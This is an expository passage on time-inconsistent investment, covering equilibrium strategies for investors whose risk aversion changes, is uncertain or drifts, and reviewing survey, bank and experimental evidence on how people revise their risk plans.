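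### A self that decides for an instant

In continuous time, a self that controls only one instant has no influence, because a share of wealth held in stock for no time earns nothing and any choice would be as good as any other. Ekeland and Lazrak solved this problem in their 2006 paper by letting the self at date t bind its immediate successors for a short time ε, then letting ε shrink to zero. They borrowed the idea from Robert Aumann's model of a market with so many traders that no single trader can move a price, although a small group can.

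Let J_t be the value that the self at date t attaches to a plan. A strategy π̂ is an equilibrium if, at every date and level of wealth and for every alternative share p,

lim (ε → 0) of [J_t(π̂) − J_t(p until t + ε, then π̂)] / ε ≥ 0.

The division by ε matters because the gain from any deviation vanishes as the deviation gets shorter. Suppose γ has risen from 2 to 4 and the investor still holds the original 62.5% in stock. Switching to 31.25% for a month raises the certainty equivalent by 0.065%, and switching for a day raises it by 0.002%. Dividing by the length of the deviation gives a gain of 0.78% a year in both cases, so the original plan fails the test.

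The test depends only on this rate, so a plan can pass even if every short deviation brings a small gain, provided the gain shrinks faster than ε. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo mention a stricter definition, the strong equilibrium, which excludes such plans.

### One value function for each self

Merton's investor needs a single function V, because all selves value wealth in the same way. When their utility functions differ, each self needs its own. Let f^s(t, x) be the expected utility, by the standards of the self at date s, of having wealth x at date t when everybody follows the equilibrium strategy. The extended Bellman system of Björk and Murgoci, whose best-known use is for investors who weigh expected wealth against its variance, then requires

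max over π of { f^s_t + [r + π(μ − r)] x f^s_x + ½π²σ²x² f^s_xx } = 0 at s = t.

To apply it, one takes the derivatives with s fixed and then sets s equal to t. The self at date t thus chooses that date's share using its own utility function, while f already accounts for the later selves' choices. Under the equilibrium strategy, every f^s must also stay constant on average. At the planning date, f^s equals the utility function U_s. If all the U_s are the same, the system reduces to Merton's equation.

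The resulting stock holding is Merton's formula with f in place of V:

πx = (μ − r)/σ² × (−f^t_x/f^t_xx).

A smooth solution of the system gives an equilibrium, but the system may have no solution, and some equilibria may not solve it. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo partly resolve this for preferences that depend on the current state, such as risk aversion that varies with wealth. Their conditions are necessary and sufficient, but apply only when decisions do not affect volatility. The share of wealth held in stocks does affect it, so their results do not cover the investor in the running example.

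### When foresight changes nothing

Suppose γ_t follows a path that the investor knows in advance, and that r, μ and σ are constant. Guess that the later selves hold shares that depend only on the date. Terminal wealth then has a lognormal distribution, and the self at date t values the plan at

x · exp( ∫ₜᵀ [r + π_u(μ − r) − ½γ_t π_u²σ²] du ).

The risk aversion in the integral is γ_t throughout, because the self at date t judges the later selves' risks by its own standards. But each later share appears in its own term. A brief deviation at date t changes only the term for date t, so the best share does not depend on what the later selves do:

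π_t = (μ − r)/(γ_t σ²).

This depends only on the date, which confirms the guess. As in the two-year tree, it is also exactly what the naive investor holds.

A sophisticated investor foresees that they will later invest more cautiously than they now want, but cannot prevent it. If risk aversion γ doubles after five years of a ten-year plan, the certainty equivalent under the investor's initial preferences is 140.0 whether or not they foresee the change. It would be 142.8 if they could commit their later self to a plan.

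Ekeland and Pirvu (2007), in *Investment and Consumption without Commitment*, were the first to apply the equilibrium to Merton's investor, and they found something similar. The investor's selves all have the same utility function but do not discount the future at a constant rate. With power utility and no final date, the equilibrium share in stock is the same as Merton's, and the selves' disagreement affects only consumption.

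Take γ = 2 and let the weight on utility s years ahead be ½e^(−0.02s) + ½e^(−0.2s). This investor cares a great deal about the next few years and then discounts the distant future slowly. The share q of wealth consumed each year must make one more unit consumed today worth as much as one more unit saved, given that the later selves will also consume q. That requires

1/q = 0.5/(0.02 + g − q) + 0.5/(0.2 + g − q),

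where g = 3.56% is the growth rate of the certainty equivalent from the first section. The solution is q = 3.6%.

Such an equation can have two solutions. With γ = 0.5, and weights of 10% and 90% on the slow and fast discount rates, the selves are in equilibrium if they all consume 5.9% of wealth a year, and also if they all consume 22.9%. If later selves will spend quickly, today's self gains little by saving and should spend quickly too. Every self would prefer the equilibrium with lower consumption. This investor has no optimal plan, because the first self would get infinite utility if every self consumed less than 4.2% a year. Ekeland and Pirvu point out that an equilibrium can exist where an optimal plan may not. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008) proved in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* that a planner who faces no risk can also have several equilibria.

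### When foresight changes today's holding

The coincidence between the naive and sophisticated investors fails when today's result affects how well, by today's standards, the later selves will invest.

A floor on wealth can have this effect only if it changes. If all selves want final wealth of at least 80, each puts a known share of the wealth above the cost of guaranteeing that amount in stock, and the argument above applies to this excess. Suppose instead that γ stays at 2 in the two-year tree but the investor adopts the floor of 80 only after year one. If the stock falls in year one, the later self has little wealth above the floor and puts almost everything in bonds. A sophisticated first self anticipates this and holds 65.1% in stock in year one, while a naive one holds 66.9%.

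Random investment opportunities have a larger effect. In the earlier market, λ is 0.25 for five years and then either 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose γ also rises from 2 to 4 after year five. A naive investor expects to exploit the good opportunities with γ = 2, and insures against the bad ones by arranging to have 16% more wealth in the bad case, apart from the usual gains and losses on the stock. A sophisticated investor knows that the later self will exploit the good opportunities less, which makes them worth less to the first self, and so arranges to have only 12% more wealth in the bad case.

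The later self's greater risk aversion costs the first self about 4% of initial wealth. Anticipating the change is worth only about 0.04%, and only a commitment could prevent the loss.

Foresight is also useful when risk aversion reacts to the market. In the tree, the sophisticated investor held 66.4% instead of 66.9% when γ rose only after a fall. *A Multi Period Equilibrium Pricing Model* (Pirvu and Zhang, 2018) studies a related case with exponential utility, where absolute risk aversion α changes at random and traded assets can only partly hedge the investor's income. The equilibrium holding is the myopic portfolio plus a term that offsets the income and the later selves' gains, both valued with today's α.

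They use this to price a derivative that pays when the temperature is high, for an investor whose income depends on the weather. When α can rise by 20%, the price is between 4% below and 17% above the price for an investor who never updates α. This difference combines the effects of the change in α and of foreseeing it.

### An investor who does not know their own γ

Investors may also be unsure of their own risk aversion γ and able only to assign probabilities to its possible values. In 2023 Sascha Desmettre and Mogens Steffensen proposed a criterion for this case. For each γ they compute a plan's certainty equivalent, which is an amount of money, and then average these amounts. Averaging the utilities would make little sense, because utilities with different γ have different units.

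With a single known γ, this criterion ranks plans as expected utility does and is consistent. Averaging certainty equivalents over several values of γ breaks the consistency. For each γ, today's expected utility is the average of the expected utilities at later nodes. Certainty equivalents do not average this way, because the conversion from utility to money is nonlinear and differs for each γ.

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion*, describe the equilibria in closed form. Let a(t) be the volatility of the portfolio, which is σ times the stock share, and let

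v_a(t) = ∫ₜᵀ a(s)² ds

be the variance of logarithmic wealth still to come. If the later shares depend only on the date, the certainty equivalent for a given γ contains the factor e^(−γv/2). Raising the volatility by a small amount k for a time ε changes that certainty equivalent in proportion to

e^(−γv/2) · (λ − γa) · kε.

In equilibrium these changes average to zero over the possible values of γ, which gives the rule

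a(t) = h(v_a(t)) λ(t), with h(v) = E[e^(−γv/2)] / E[γe^(−γv/2)],

where E is the average over γ. The function 1/h is itself an average of γ, in which each value counts in proportion to its certainty equivalent. Cautious values of γ give smaller certainty equivalents and so count for less, and this effect is stronger when more risk lies ahead.

Suppose γ has a gamma distribution with mean 2 and scale 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1. In the market of the running example the rule becomes

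stock share = 1.25 / (2 − λ²(T − t)/8).

| Years left | Weighted average of γ | Equilibrium share in stock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.84 | 67.8% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 65.0% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 62.5% |

The share falls as the planning date approaches, although neither the market nor the investor's knowledge of γ has changed. If the first self could fix one share for all twenty years, it would choose 68.3%. After ten years, a self with the same power would choose 65.2%. Being unable to commit to 68.3% costs the first self only 0.08% of initial wealth. An investor who plans for ten years and then extends to twenty has held two to three percentage points too little stock, at a cost of about 0.03%.

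### Where the averaging leads

The rule can give strange results when the investor is very unsure about γ. If the mean of γ stays at 2 but the scale is 4, there is a 38% chance that γ is below 0.5, and the equilibrium share twenty years out is 167%. At 32 years the share becomes infinite, and for longer horizons no equilibrium exists among strategies that depend only on the date. This happens because values of γ near zero give by far the largest certainty equivalents in money, so they dominate the average. Cheng and colleagues show that, in general, a long-term investor's share moves toward the one that suits the lowest possible γ.

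For the same reason, a rise in the possible values of γ can lead the investor to take more risk. If the variance still to come is 1, an investor whose γ is equally likely to be 2 or 4 has a weighted average γ of 2.54. If γ is instead equally likely to be 2 or 8, the average falls to 2.28, because the certainty equivalent at γ = 8 is too small to carry much weight. In the running example, accumulating a variance of 1 would take 64 years at 62.5% in stock, so the effect requires a very long plan or a more volatile market.

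Liang, Wang and Xia (2025), in *An Integral Equation in Portfolio Selection with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, had already proved that exactly one equilibrium of this type exists if h is bounded and the variance of γ is finite. Their proof also covers limits on borrowing and short selling. Desmettre and Steffensen had reduced the case of two possible values of γ to three differential equations without showing that these have a solution. Cheng and colleagues needed a different argument because the gamma distribution makes h unbounded. They find that there is at most one equilibrium if the mean of γ is finite.

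If the mean of γ is infinite, holding no stock is always an equilibrium. When the later selves hold none, there is no future risk to reduce the weight on high values of γ, so today's self applies the ordinary mean and any amount of stock is too much. If the later selves do hold stock, the highest values of γ already get little weight, and today's self may hold some too.

For some distributions this produces infinitely many equilibria. In each of them the investor holds stock until a certain date and none afterward. Cheng and colleagues work out a family of distributions in which E[e^(−γy)] = e^(−y^c), with c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.75 and a ten-year plan in the running example, three of the equilibria are:

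| Date from which the investor holds no stock | Share in stock today | Average certainty equivalent of 100, in discounted money |
|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 87.8% | 115.8 |
| Year 5 | 62.1% | 105.3 |
| Today | 0% | 100.0 |

If c is 0.5 or less, only the equilibrium without stock remains.

Cheng and colleagues propose that the investor choose the equilibrium that is best for the first self, which here is the one with stock until year 10. They prove that if such a best equilibrium exists, no later self prefers another one. But a self who expects its successors to hold no stock should still hold none, even if all of them would be better off in the equilibrium with stock.

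### An investor who watches γ drift

Desmettre and Steffensen's investor never learns anything about γ. In *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025) study an investor who knows today's γ and expects it to change at random. The logarithm of γ drifts at a yearly rate m with volatility s, and its shocks may be correlated with those of the stock.

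This investor values terminal wealth with the γ that will apply on the planning date, not with today's. For each possible final γ, one computes the certainty equivalent of the plan, given that γ ends there, and then averages the logarithms of these amounts. If the final γ were certain, this would be ordinary expected utility, and the investor would hold one constant share throughout. The uncertainty makes the criterion inconsistent, so De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues extend the Bellman system to one function for each possible final γ and look for an equilibrium. They find

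π_t = (μ − r)/(σ² E_t[γ_T]) + hedge, with E_t[γ_T] = γ_t · e^((m + s²/2)(T − t)).

The hedge offsets changes in the investor's own risk aversion, and disappears if these are uncorrelated with the stock.

Their numerical example uses the market of the running example and starts from γ = 2, with m = 2% and s = 4%. Ten years before the planning date, the expected final γ is 2.46 and the share without the hedge is 51%. Forty years before the date, the share is 27%. If γ instead drifts downward by 2% a year, the share ten years before the date is 76%.

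A sophisticated investor who knew the future path of γ and judged the plan by today's γ would hold 62.5% in all these cases. The choice of whose preferences count therefore changes today's portfolio by more than ten percentage points, far more than foresight did in the examples above.

The size of the hedge is less certain. De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues solved their equations with neural networks and report that the hedge is too small to matter when γ drifts upward. At forty years, the share is 27.2% whether the correlation is 0, 0.6 or 1. When γ drifts downward and the correlation is 0.6, the hedge adds about 2 percentage points to a share of 135%.

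These figures are hard to reconcile with the equations. If the same shocks drive γ and the stock (a correlation of 1), the equations have an exact solution in which the investor holds (μ − r)/σ², or 125%, at every date and for every γ, whereas the networks gave 27.2%. The exact share is high because of the step "given that γ ends there". Under perfect correlation, anyone who knows the final γ also knows the final stock price, so within each scenario a constant stock share carries no risk for the criterion to penalise. The criterion then reduces to the average of the logarithms, which is what an investor with logarithmic utility maximises.

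With a correlation of 0.6, the same calculation removes 36% of the stock's variance from each scenario and gives a share of about 65% at ten years instead of 51%. The sign of the correlation hardly matters, so the formula gives a larger stock share whether the investor becomes more cautious when the stock falls or when it rises. Neither result resembles a hedge that such an investor would recognise. The formula is safest when γ changes for reasons unrelated to the market, such as health.

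### Plans that every self would like to replace

An equilibrium is a plan that the investor will carry out, but it need not be a good one. Ekeland and Lazrak compare it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best reply leads to an outcome that both dislike.

In Ekeland and Pirvu's model, for example, every self of the consumer with γ = 2 consumes 3.6% of wealth a year in equilibrium. If they all consumed 2.9% instead, each would be as well off as it would be in equilibrium with 6% more wealth. No self will cut its consumption first, because each would rather consume more now and leave the saving to later selves.

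Changing risk aversion can create the same dilemma. Suppose the investor plans for ten years and γ alternates every year, starting at 2 and ending at 4. Each self in equilibrium holds its own best share, 62.5% or 31.25%. Compare this with holding 46.9%, halfway between them, in all ten years. The losses, relative to each self's ideal plan and as a share of wealth, are:

| Self at the start of | γ | Loss in equilibrium | Loss with 46.9% throughout |
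|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Year 2 | 4 | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Year 8 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Year 9 | 2 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Year 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.2% |

Every self gains from the compromise except the one in year 10, which has no successor to restrain and so will return to 31.25%. The self in year 9 therefore gets nothing for its own restraint and returns to 62.5%, and the same reasoning undoes the compromise in every earlier year.

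A single permanent rise in γ does not create this dilemma. The later self already has the share it wants for all the remaining years, so a commitment could help the first self only at the later self's expense. Ekeland and Pirvu doubt that the first self is entitled to impose one, because the later self has to carry out the plan and bear its consequences.

Pirvu and Zhang show that, in a market with two trading dates, one stock and no outside income, the equilibrium beats the original plan when judged by the later self's α. Both plans start with the same holding and differ only in the later self's choice, so this measure must favor the plan in which that self chooses freely. The original plan is better by construction when judged by the first self's α.

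The alternating investor can escape the dilemma if someone else enforces the compromise. In this example, a fund would have to hold 46.9% in stock and charge slightly more than 0.2% of wealth for leaving early. The investor's year-10 self would then stay, and so would all the earlier selves.

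## How investors and experimental subjects revise their plans, 1997 to 2025

Equilibrium strategies suit an investor who foresees changes in their own risk aversion. Economists have looked for such people in household surveys, bank records and experiments. They cannot tell from holdings alone whether risk aversion has changed, because Merton's share also depends on the investor's expectations about the stock. In the running example, an investor halves the share in stock if γ doubles or if the return they expect falls from 7% to 4.5%.

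### Household portfolios after gains and losses

Some economists think that people become less risk-averse as they grow richer because they have a habit, a level of consumption they refuse to give up. They keep enough in riskless assets to pay for the habit and invest only the rest, much like the investor with a floor of 80 in an earlier section. As their wealth grows, paying for the habit takes a smaller part of it, so the share in stock should rise.

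Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008), in *Do Wealth Fluctuations Generate Time-Varying Risk Aversion?*, tested this with the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which interviews the same American families repeatedly. They compared each household with itself five years earlier (1984 to 1999) or two years earlier (1999 to 2003). Their main regressions use 1,234 and 1,455 observations, all from households that held stock at both dates.

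Suppose a household has half of its liquid wealth in stock because the other half pays for its habitual spending. If its wealth grows by 10%, that spending takes up 45.5% of its wealth, and the share in stock should rise to 54.5%. The estimate for the earlier period implies a fall to 49.87%, and the estimate for the later period implies a rise to about 50.2%. Households did not catch up afterward either, since the largest estimate of a delayed effect would take the share to 50.4%. People misreport their wealth, which could hide a real effect, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also predicted wealth changes from inheritances and income growth. The resulting estimates were less precise but also gave no sign of a rise.

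Households mostly left their portfolios alone. Brunnermeier and Nagel calculated how far each household's stock share would have drifted without any trading, and found that the actual share moved about three quarters as far. For example, if stock doubles against the bond, a 50% share drifts to 66.7% without trading, but the estimate implies that the household ends at 62.5%. Some of this measured inertia may come from trades that people forgot to report, but other economists have found similar inertia in records of retirement accounts. If fixed trading costs caused the inertia, households should ignore small drifts and correct large ones. In the data, inertia weakened somewhat after large drifts but stayed strong, so Brunnermeier and Nagel suspect that the effort of paying attention, rather than trading costs, explains it.

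The results favor constant relative risk aversion over habit models, at least for changes in a household's own wealth. (De Gennaro Aquino and colleagues, whose investor expects γ to drift, cite the study as evidence that risk aversion varies, which is the opposite of its main finding.) But the regressions remove any change common to all households in a region in a given year, so they would miss a rise in risk aversion if a crash made everyone more cautious at once. They would also miss a household that became more cautious but did not act on it.

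Later work has not settled the matter. In *Wealth fluctuations and investment in risky assets*, Paya and Wang ask the same question about British households, include pension wealth, and find that the answer depends on the measure. One difficulty, according to *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (2023), is that investors differ in ways researchers cannot observe, so the effect of wealth shows up only in changes in the same person over time.

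### Bank clients before and after the crash of 2008

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2018), in *Time varying risk aversion*, measured risk aversion with survey questions. A large Italian bank surveyed 1,686 clients in the summer of 2007, and in June 2009 the same survey company interviewed 666 of them again. One question offered four combinations of risk and return, from very high return with very high risk down to low return with no risk. Another asked clients to imagine a room with two doors, one hiding 10,000 euros and the other nothing. They could also leave by a service door with a sure amount, which the interviewer raised step by step until they accepted. The risk premium is the gamble's expected value of 5,000 euros minus the amount accepted.

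| | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who chose low return and no risk | 16% | 43% |
| Average risk premium, euros | 792 | 2,215 |
| Median risk premium, euros | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Average risk premium of clients without financial losses, euros | 649 | 2,260 |
| Average expected return on stock over the next year | 7.3% | 4.5% |

The odds in the door question never changed, so gloomier beliefs about the stock market cannot explain the new answers. Losses of wealth do not explain them either, because the 295 clients who had lost nothing became as cautious as the rest. On this point Guiso and colleagues agree with Brunnermeier and Nagel. Fear of losing income could also have changed the answers, but government employees and pensioners, whose incomes were safe, changed about as much as other clients.

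The direction of the change is more credible than its size. With exponential utility, the median client's α would have risen 5.5 times. For someone with the sample's average financial assets, about 159,000 euros in 2007 and 142,000 in 2009, relative risk aversion would have risen from 13 to 65. In the running example's market, this person would cut the stock share from 9.6% to 1.9%. The clients' actual average stock share fell only from 11% to 8%, partly because of price changes. People seem to be more cautious with a hypothetical 10,000 euros than with their savings.

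An investor with constant γ should buy after a crash. If the stock halves, a share of 62.5% shrinks to 45.5%, and the investor buys until the share is back at 62.5%. An investor whose γ has doubled sells until the share is 31.25%. Guiso and colleagues compared each client's trades with both rules. The trades went some way toward the second rule but fell well short of it. After the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008, net sales averaged 5.2% of assets among clients whose answer to the first question had become more cautious, and 2.1% among the others. This difference is only weakly significant, and there is no significant difference when clients are grouped by their answers to the door question instead.

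Lower expected returns may explain some of the selling. With an interest rate of 2%, a volatility of 20% and γ = 2, a fall in the expected return from 7.3% to 4.5% cuts Merton's share from 66% to 31%. Clients whose expectations fell most were not the ones whose risk aversion rose most, so the two changes seem to be separate, and either could have led a client to sell. About 27% of the clients who had described their expectations in 2007 declined to do so in 2009, and these clients had become especially cautious on the first question.

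Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013) surveyed customers of an online broker in England from September 2008 to June 2009. These customers put less of a hypothetical 100,000 pounds into stock as the crisis went on, but their stated attitudes to risk did not change, which would fit a change in beliefs. Guiso and colleagues think the surveys started too late, when people were already alarmed.

The Italian answers are relevant to the forward utility of Berton and colleagues, in which risk tolerance follows the stock. In the running example, their rule raises α by roughly 50% if the stock halves against the bond. The clients reported a change in the same direction but several times as large. The survey's second limit, which matters more for anyone deciding whether to sell, is that it has only two dates. The euro crisis came soon after the second, so Guiso and colleagues could not tell how long the caution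 lasted. In the earlier example of a panic, selling half the stock paid for itself only if the panic lasted at least 146 days.

### Fear in the laboratory

Guiso and colleagues suspected that fear was the cause, and in 2011 they tested whether it could produce a change this large. About half of 249 students at Northwestern University watched a five-minute torture scene from a horror film before answering the same questions as the bank's clients. Their risk premium for the gamble was $672, or 27%, higher than the other students'. The effect came entirely from students who dislike horror films, whose premium was $3,256 with the film and $2,124 without it. The film contains no news about the economy, so it should not have changed beliefs about stocks. Guiso and colleagues could not say whether fear changes the shape of the utility function or makes people give the bad outcome more weight, and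 the experiment does not show what frightened the bank's clients.

Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, ran an experiment at a trade fair for financial professionals. Half of the subjects saw an invented chart of a stock-market boom and the other half saw one of a crash, and all answered questions about how they would invest in that market. Each subject then received 200 Swiss francs and decided how much of it to put into a risky asset with a positive expected return and known odds. Subjects who had seen the boom invested 58% on average, and those who had seen the crash invested 45%. In a second task with unknown odds, the crash group invested 17% less than the boom group, although the two groups gave the same estimates of the odds. The crash group also reported more fear.

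If the share in the risky asset varies with 1/γ, as in Merton's rule, the crash chart raised γ by 29%. In the running example, that takes γ from 2 to 2.6 and the best share from 62.5% to 48.5%. Keeping the old share would then cost about 0.10 percentage points a year. If trading costs 0.5% of the amount sold, a sale would take more than eight months to recover its cost, and the fear caused by a chart is unlikely to last that long.

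Other researchers have had trouble finding the effect. König-Kersting and Trautmann (2018) repeated the test with students and found no difference between boom and crash, no systematic emotional reaction and no effect of fear on investment. They took this as a sign that professionals differ from other people. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019) found no systematic effect of priming, the technique of bringing an idea to mind before a task, in a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants from a wider population. Participants took more risk the better they felt, and fear had no special role. *From gloom to doom* (2019) found that priming effects depend on the financial context. Masters et al. (2025), in *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over*, found carryover effects only among men and doubted some of the claimed links between particular emotions and risk taking.

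These studies weaken the case that fear raises risk aversion, but they do not refute the bank survey, whose respondents had lived through a real crash. None of the replications sampled financial professionals, so the original result could still hold for them.

### The horizon people have in mind

He and Hu (2010), in *Household Investment*, used the Survey of Consumer Finances, in which American households report how far ahead they plan. Households that reported longer horizons held more of their wealth in stock, and this relationship was different for households with a foreseeable expense.

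Samuelson and Merton would not have predicted this for households with power utility and independent returns. Other theories from the section on horizons would, such as Gollier and Zeckhauser's convex risk tolerance, or hedging against worse investment opportunities when returns revert to the mean. In all these theories, the horizon matters because it is when the investor will need the money. But He and Hu separated the reported horizon into an objective part and one that reflects how the household mentally sorts its money, and found that the second had the greater effect. They concluded that people invest for the horizon at which they perceive the risk, regardless of when they need the money.

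Checking results often can lead people to judge risk over a short horizon. Experiments since Gneezy and Potters (1997) have found that people take more risk when they receive feedback less often. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the usual explanation with a gamble that wins 2 or loses 1 with equal probability. The chance of being behind is one half after one round, one quarter after two, and one eighth after three. Someone who weighs losses 2.5 times as heavily as gains refuses a single round, which is worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 to them, but accepts two rounds if they look only at the total, which is worth 1.5 − 1.25 = 0.25. An investor of this kind who starts checking a portfolio daily instead of yearly will want to sell stock, although neither the planning date nor the degree of loss aversion has changed.

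A survey of reported horizons records each household only once, and it cannot rule out that cautious people simply report shorter horizons. Observing an investor regret a change of horizon would require data on the date the investor first planned for, the holdings chosen for that date, and the holdings after the date moved. None of the studies here has all three, so nobody has yet tested on real investors the disagreement that Berton and colleagues derive between plans for different dates.

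Experiments on near and distant risks have a similar gap. Andries and colleagues modeled an investor who always intends to take more risk next year, based on experiments such as one by Noussair and Wu in 2006. Many of its subjects took more risk when the result and the payment were months away than when both were immediate. But someone who discounts late payments, or doubts that they will arrive, treats a distant gamble as a smaller one and may take it even if their risk aversion is the same. To show that people change their minds, the experimenter would have to offer the same gamble again once it was near.

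### Naive, resolute or sophisticated

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether they foresee that they will revise their plans, because naive and sophisticated planners often act alike. In 2009 John Hey and Gianna Lotito therefore asked experimental subjects both to make choices in a set of decision trees and to say how much each tree was worth to them.

In the money pump, naive and resolute investors would both place a value of 101.0 on the chance to buy the gamble, because they expect to keep it, while a sophisticated investor would value it at 100. The valuation therefore identifies the sophisticated investor, but only the later choice separates the naive investor from the resolute one.

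Hey and Lotito found that most subjects were naive or resolute, with slightly more naive than resolute, and that very few were sophisticated. In Hey and Panaccione's later experiment, most subjects were resolute. Neither result gives much support to the equilibrium models, because those models assume that people are sophisticated.

The inconsistency in these experiments comes from preferences that violate expected utility, not from changes in any subject's γ. A subject who maximises expected utility makes the same choices under all three labels, so the experiments can classify only subjects who violate it. The classification also depends on how well the researchers' formula fits each subject's preferences. It is also easier to be resolute about a plan made a few minutes ago for a modest prize than about a retirement account.

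An earlier experiment suggests that people are not resolute. Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1998) split expected utility into four principles of dynamic choice and tested each with a separate group of subjects, as Heimer and colleagues recount. The only principle that failed was timing independence, which requires people to choose the same option whether they decide before or after a chance event. Resolute people satisfy this principle because they do afterward what they decided beforehand. In terms of Lotito's three principles, these subjects violated dynamic consistency and satisfied the other two.

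### Traders who had to state their plans

Heimer and colleagues obtained records of 187,521 clients of an online brokerage from June 2013 to August 2015. The clients bet on price changes, mostly in currencies, and usually with borrowed money. Half of the positions lasted less than 3.6 hours. For each position, the brokerage required the trader to set a gain and a loss at which it would close the position automatically. Traders could move these limits at any time or close the position by hand, and the brokerage recorded both.

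Heimer and colleagues report that 46% of traders usually set the loss limit closer to the opening price than the gain limit, which they call a loss-exit plan. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and 22% kept the brokerage's default, which set both limits at equal distances. The most common response to a losing position was to move the loss limit further away, and the most common response to a winning position was to close it by hand before it reached the gain limit.

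An experiment with known odds showed the same pattern. It offered 295 people a 50-cent bet with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake. One group could bet only once. A second could bet up to 26 times and stop at any point. A third could also bet up to 26 times, but had to choose a gain limit and a loss limit beforehand and could not change them. Those in the third group who bet set gain limits averaging $7.99 and loss limits averaging $4.20.

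| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Brokerage: distance of gain limit minus distance of loss limit, median position, in percentage points after leverage | 3.94 | −5.46 |
| Brokerage: skewness of returns | 0.3 | −3.3 |
| Experiment: chance of ending with a loss | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Experiment: chance of ending with a gain | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The traders planned for positive skewness, meaning many small losses and a few large gains, but got the opposite. In the experiment, people who were free to stop were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

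The brokerage records alone don't prove inconsistency, because a trader might move a limit in response to news or might never have taken a compulsory limit seriously. The experiment excludes news. A change in γ can't explain its results either, because a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer refuses every fair bet, whatever the value of γ. Heimer and colleagues explain the pattern by prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses from a reference point, avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses, and give small probabilities too much weight.

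Suppose there are two rounds and people plan to stop after a loss. At the start, the chance of two wins is one quarter, which they overrate. After one win, the chance is one half, which they do not overrate, so they stop because they are cautious about gains. After one loss, they continue because they are willing to take risks when losing. The date and the criterion stay the same throughout, so the inconsistency comes from the criterion itself, as it does for Raiffa's urn.

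These bettors took more risk after a loss, while the Italian bank's clients became more cautious after a crash. Models in which risk aversion rises when the stock falls, including habit models and the rule of Berton and colleagues, fit the clients but not the traders. Heimer and colleagues cite a possible explanation for the difference from Imas (2016), who argued that people chase paper losses but become cautious once they have closed the position at a loss. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the bank's clients became more cautious even when they had lost nothing.

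Some people did foresee that they would revise their plans. About 95% of participants who could set binding limits started betting, 13 percentage points more than in the group that was free to stop. The difference must include people who, like sophisticated planners, would not trust themselves without binding limits. But each participant saw only one version, so the experiment cannot show which individuals were sophisticated, or how many of those who bet without binding limits expected to keep to a plan.

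Heimer and colleagues tested whether the plan or the later behavior better reflects what people want. They had another 160 people bet once, then asked for the most they were willing to win or lose in total. The answers again allowed for much larger gains than losses, and the researchers took this as support for the plan. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the question closely resembles the one used to elicit a plan. If the plan is the right standard, then in their simulations with prospect theory a binding commitment is worth up to 83 cents to a sophisticated bettor who stakes 50 cents a round, and a naive bettor could lose the equivalent of up to a dollar.

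Few limits outside the laboratory are binding. In a further experiment with 149 people, some learned before betting that they could override their limits. They were as willing to start as people with binding limits, yet 80.7% of those who reached a limit kept betting. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment". They apply it to a European rule that requires brokers and advisers to notify clients whose portfolios have lost 10% since the start of the quarter. They expect that most clients will probably ignore the notice, and that some may buy riskier assets because they count on it to stop them in time.
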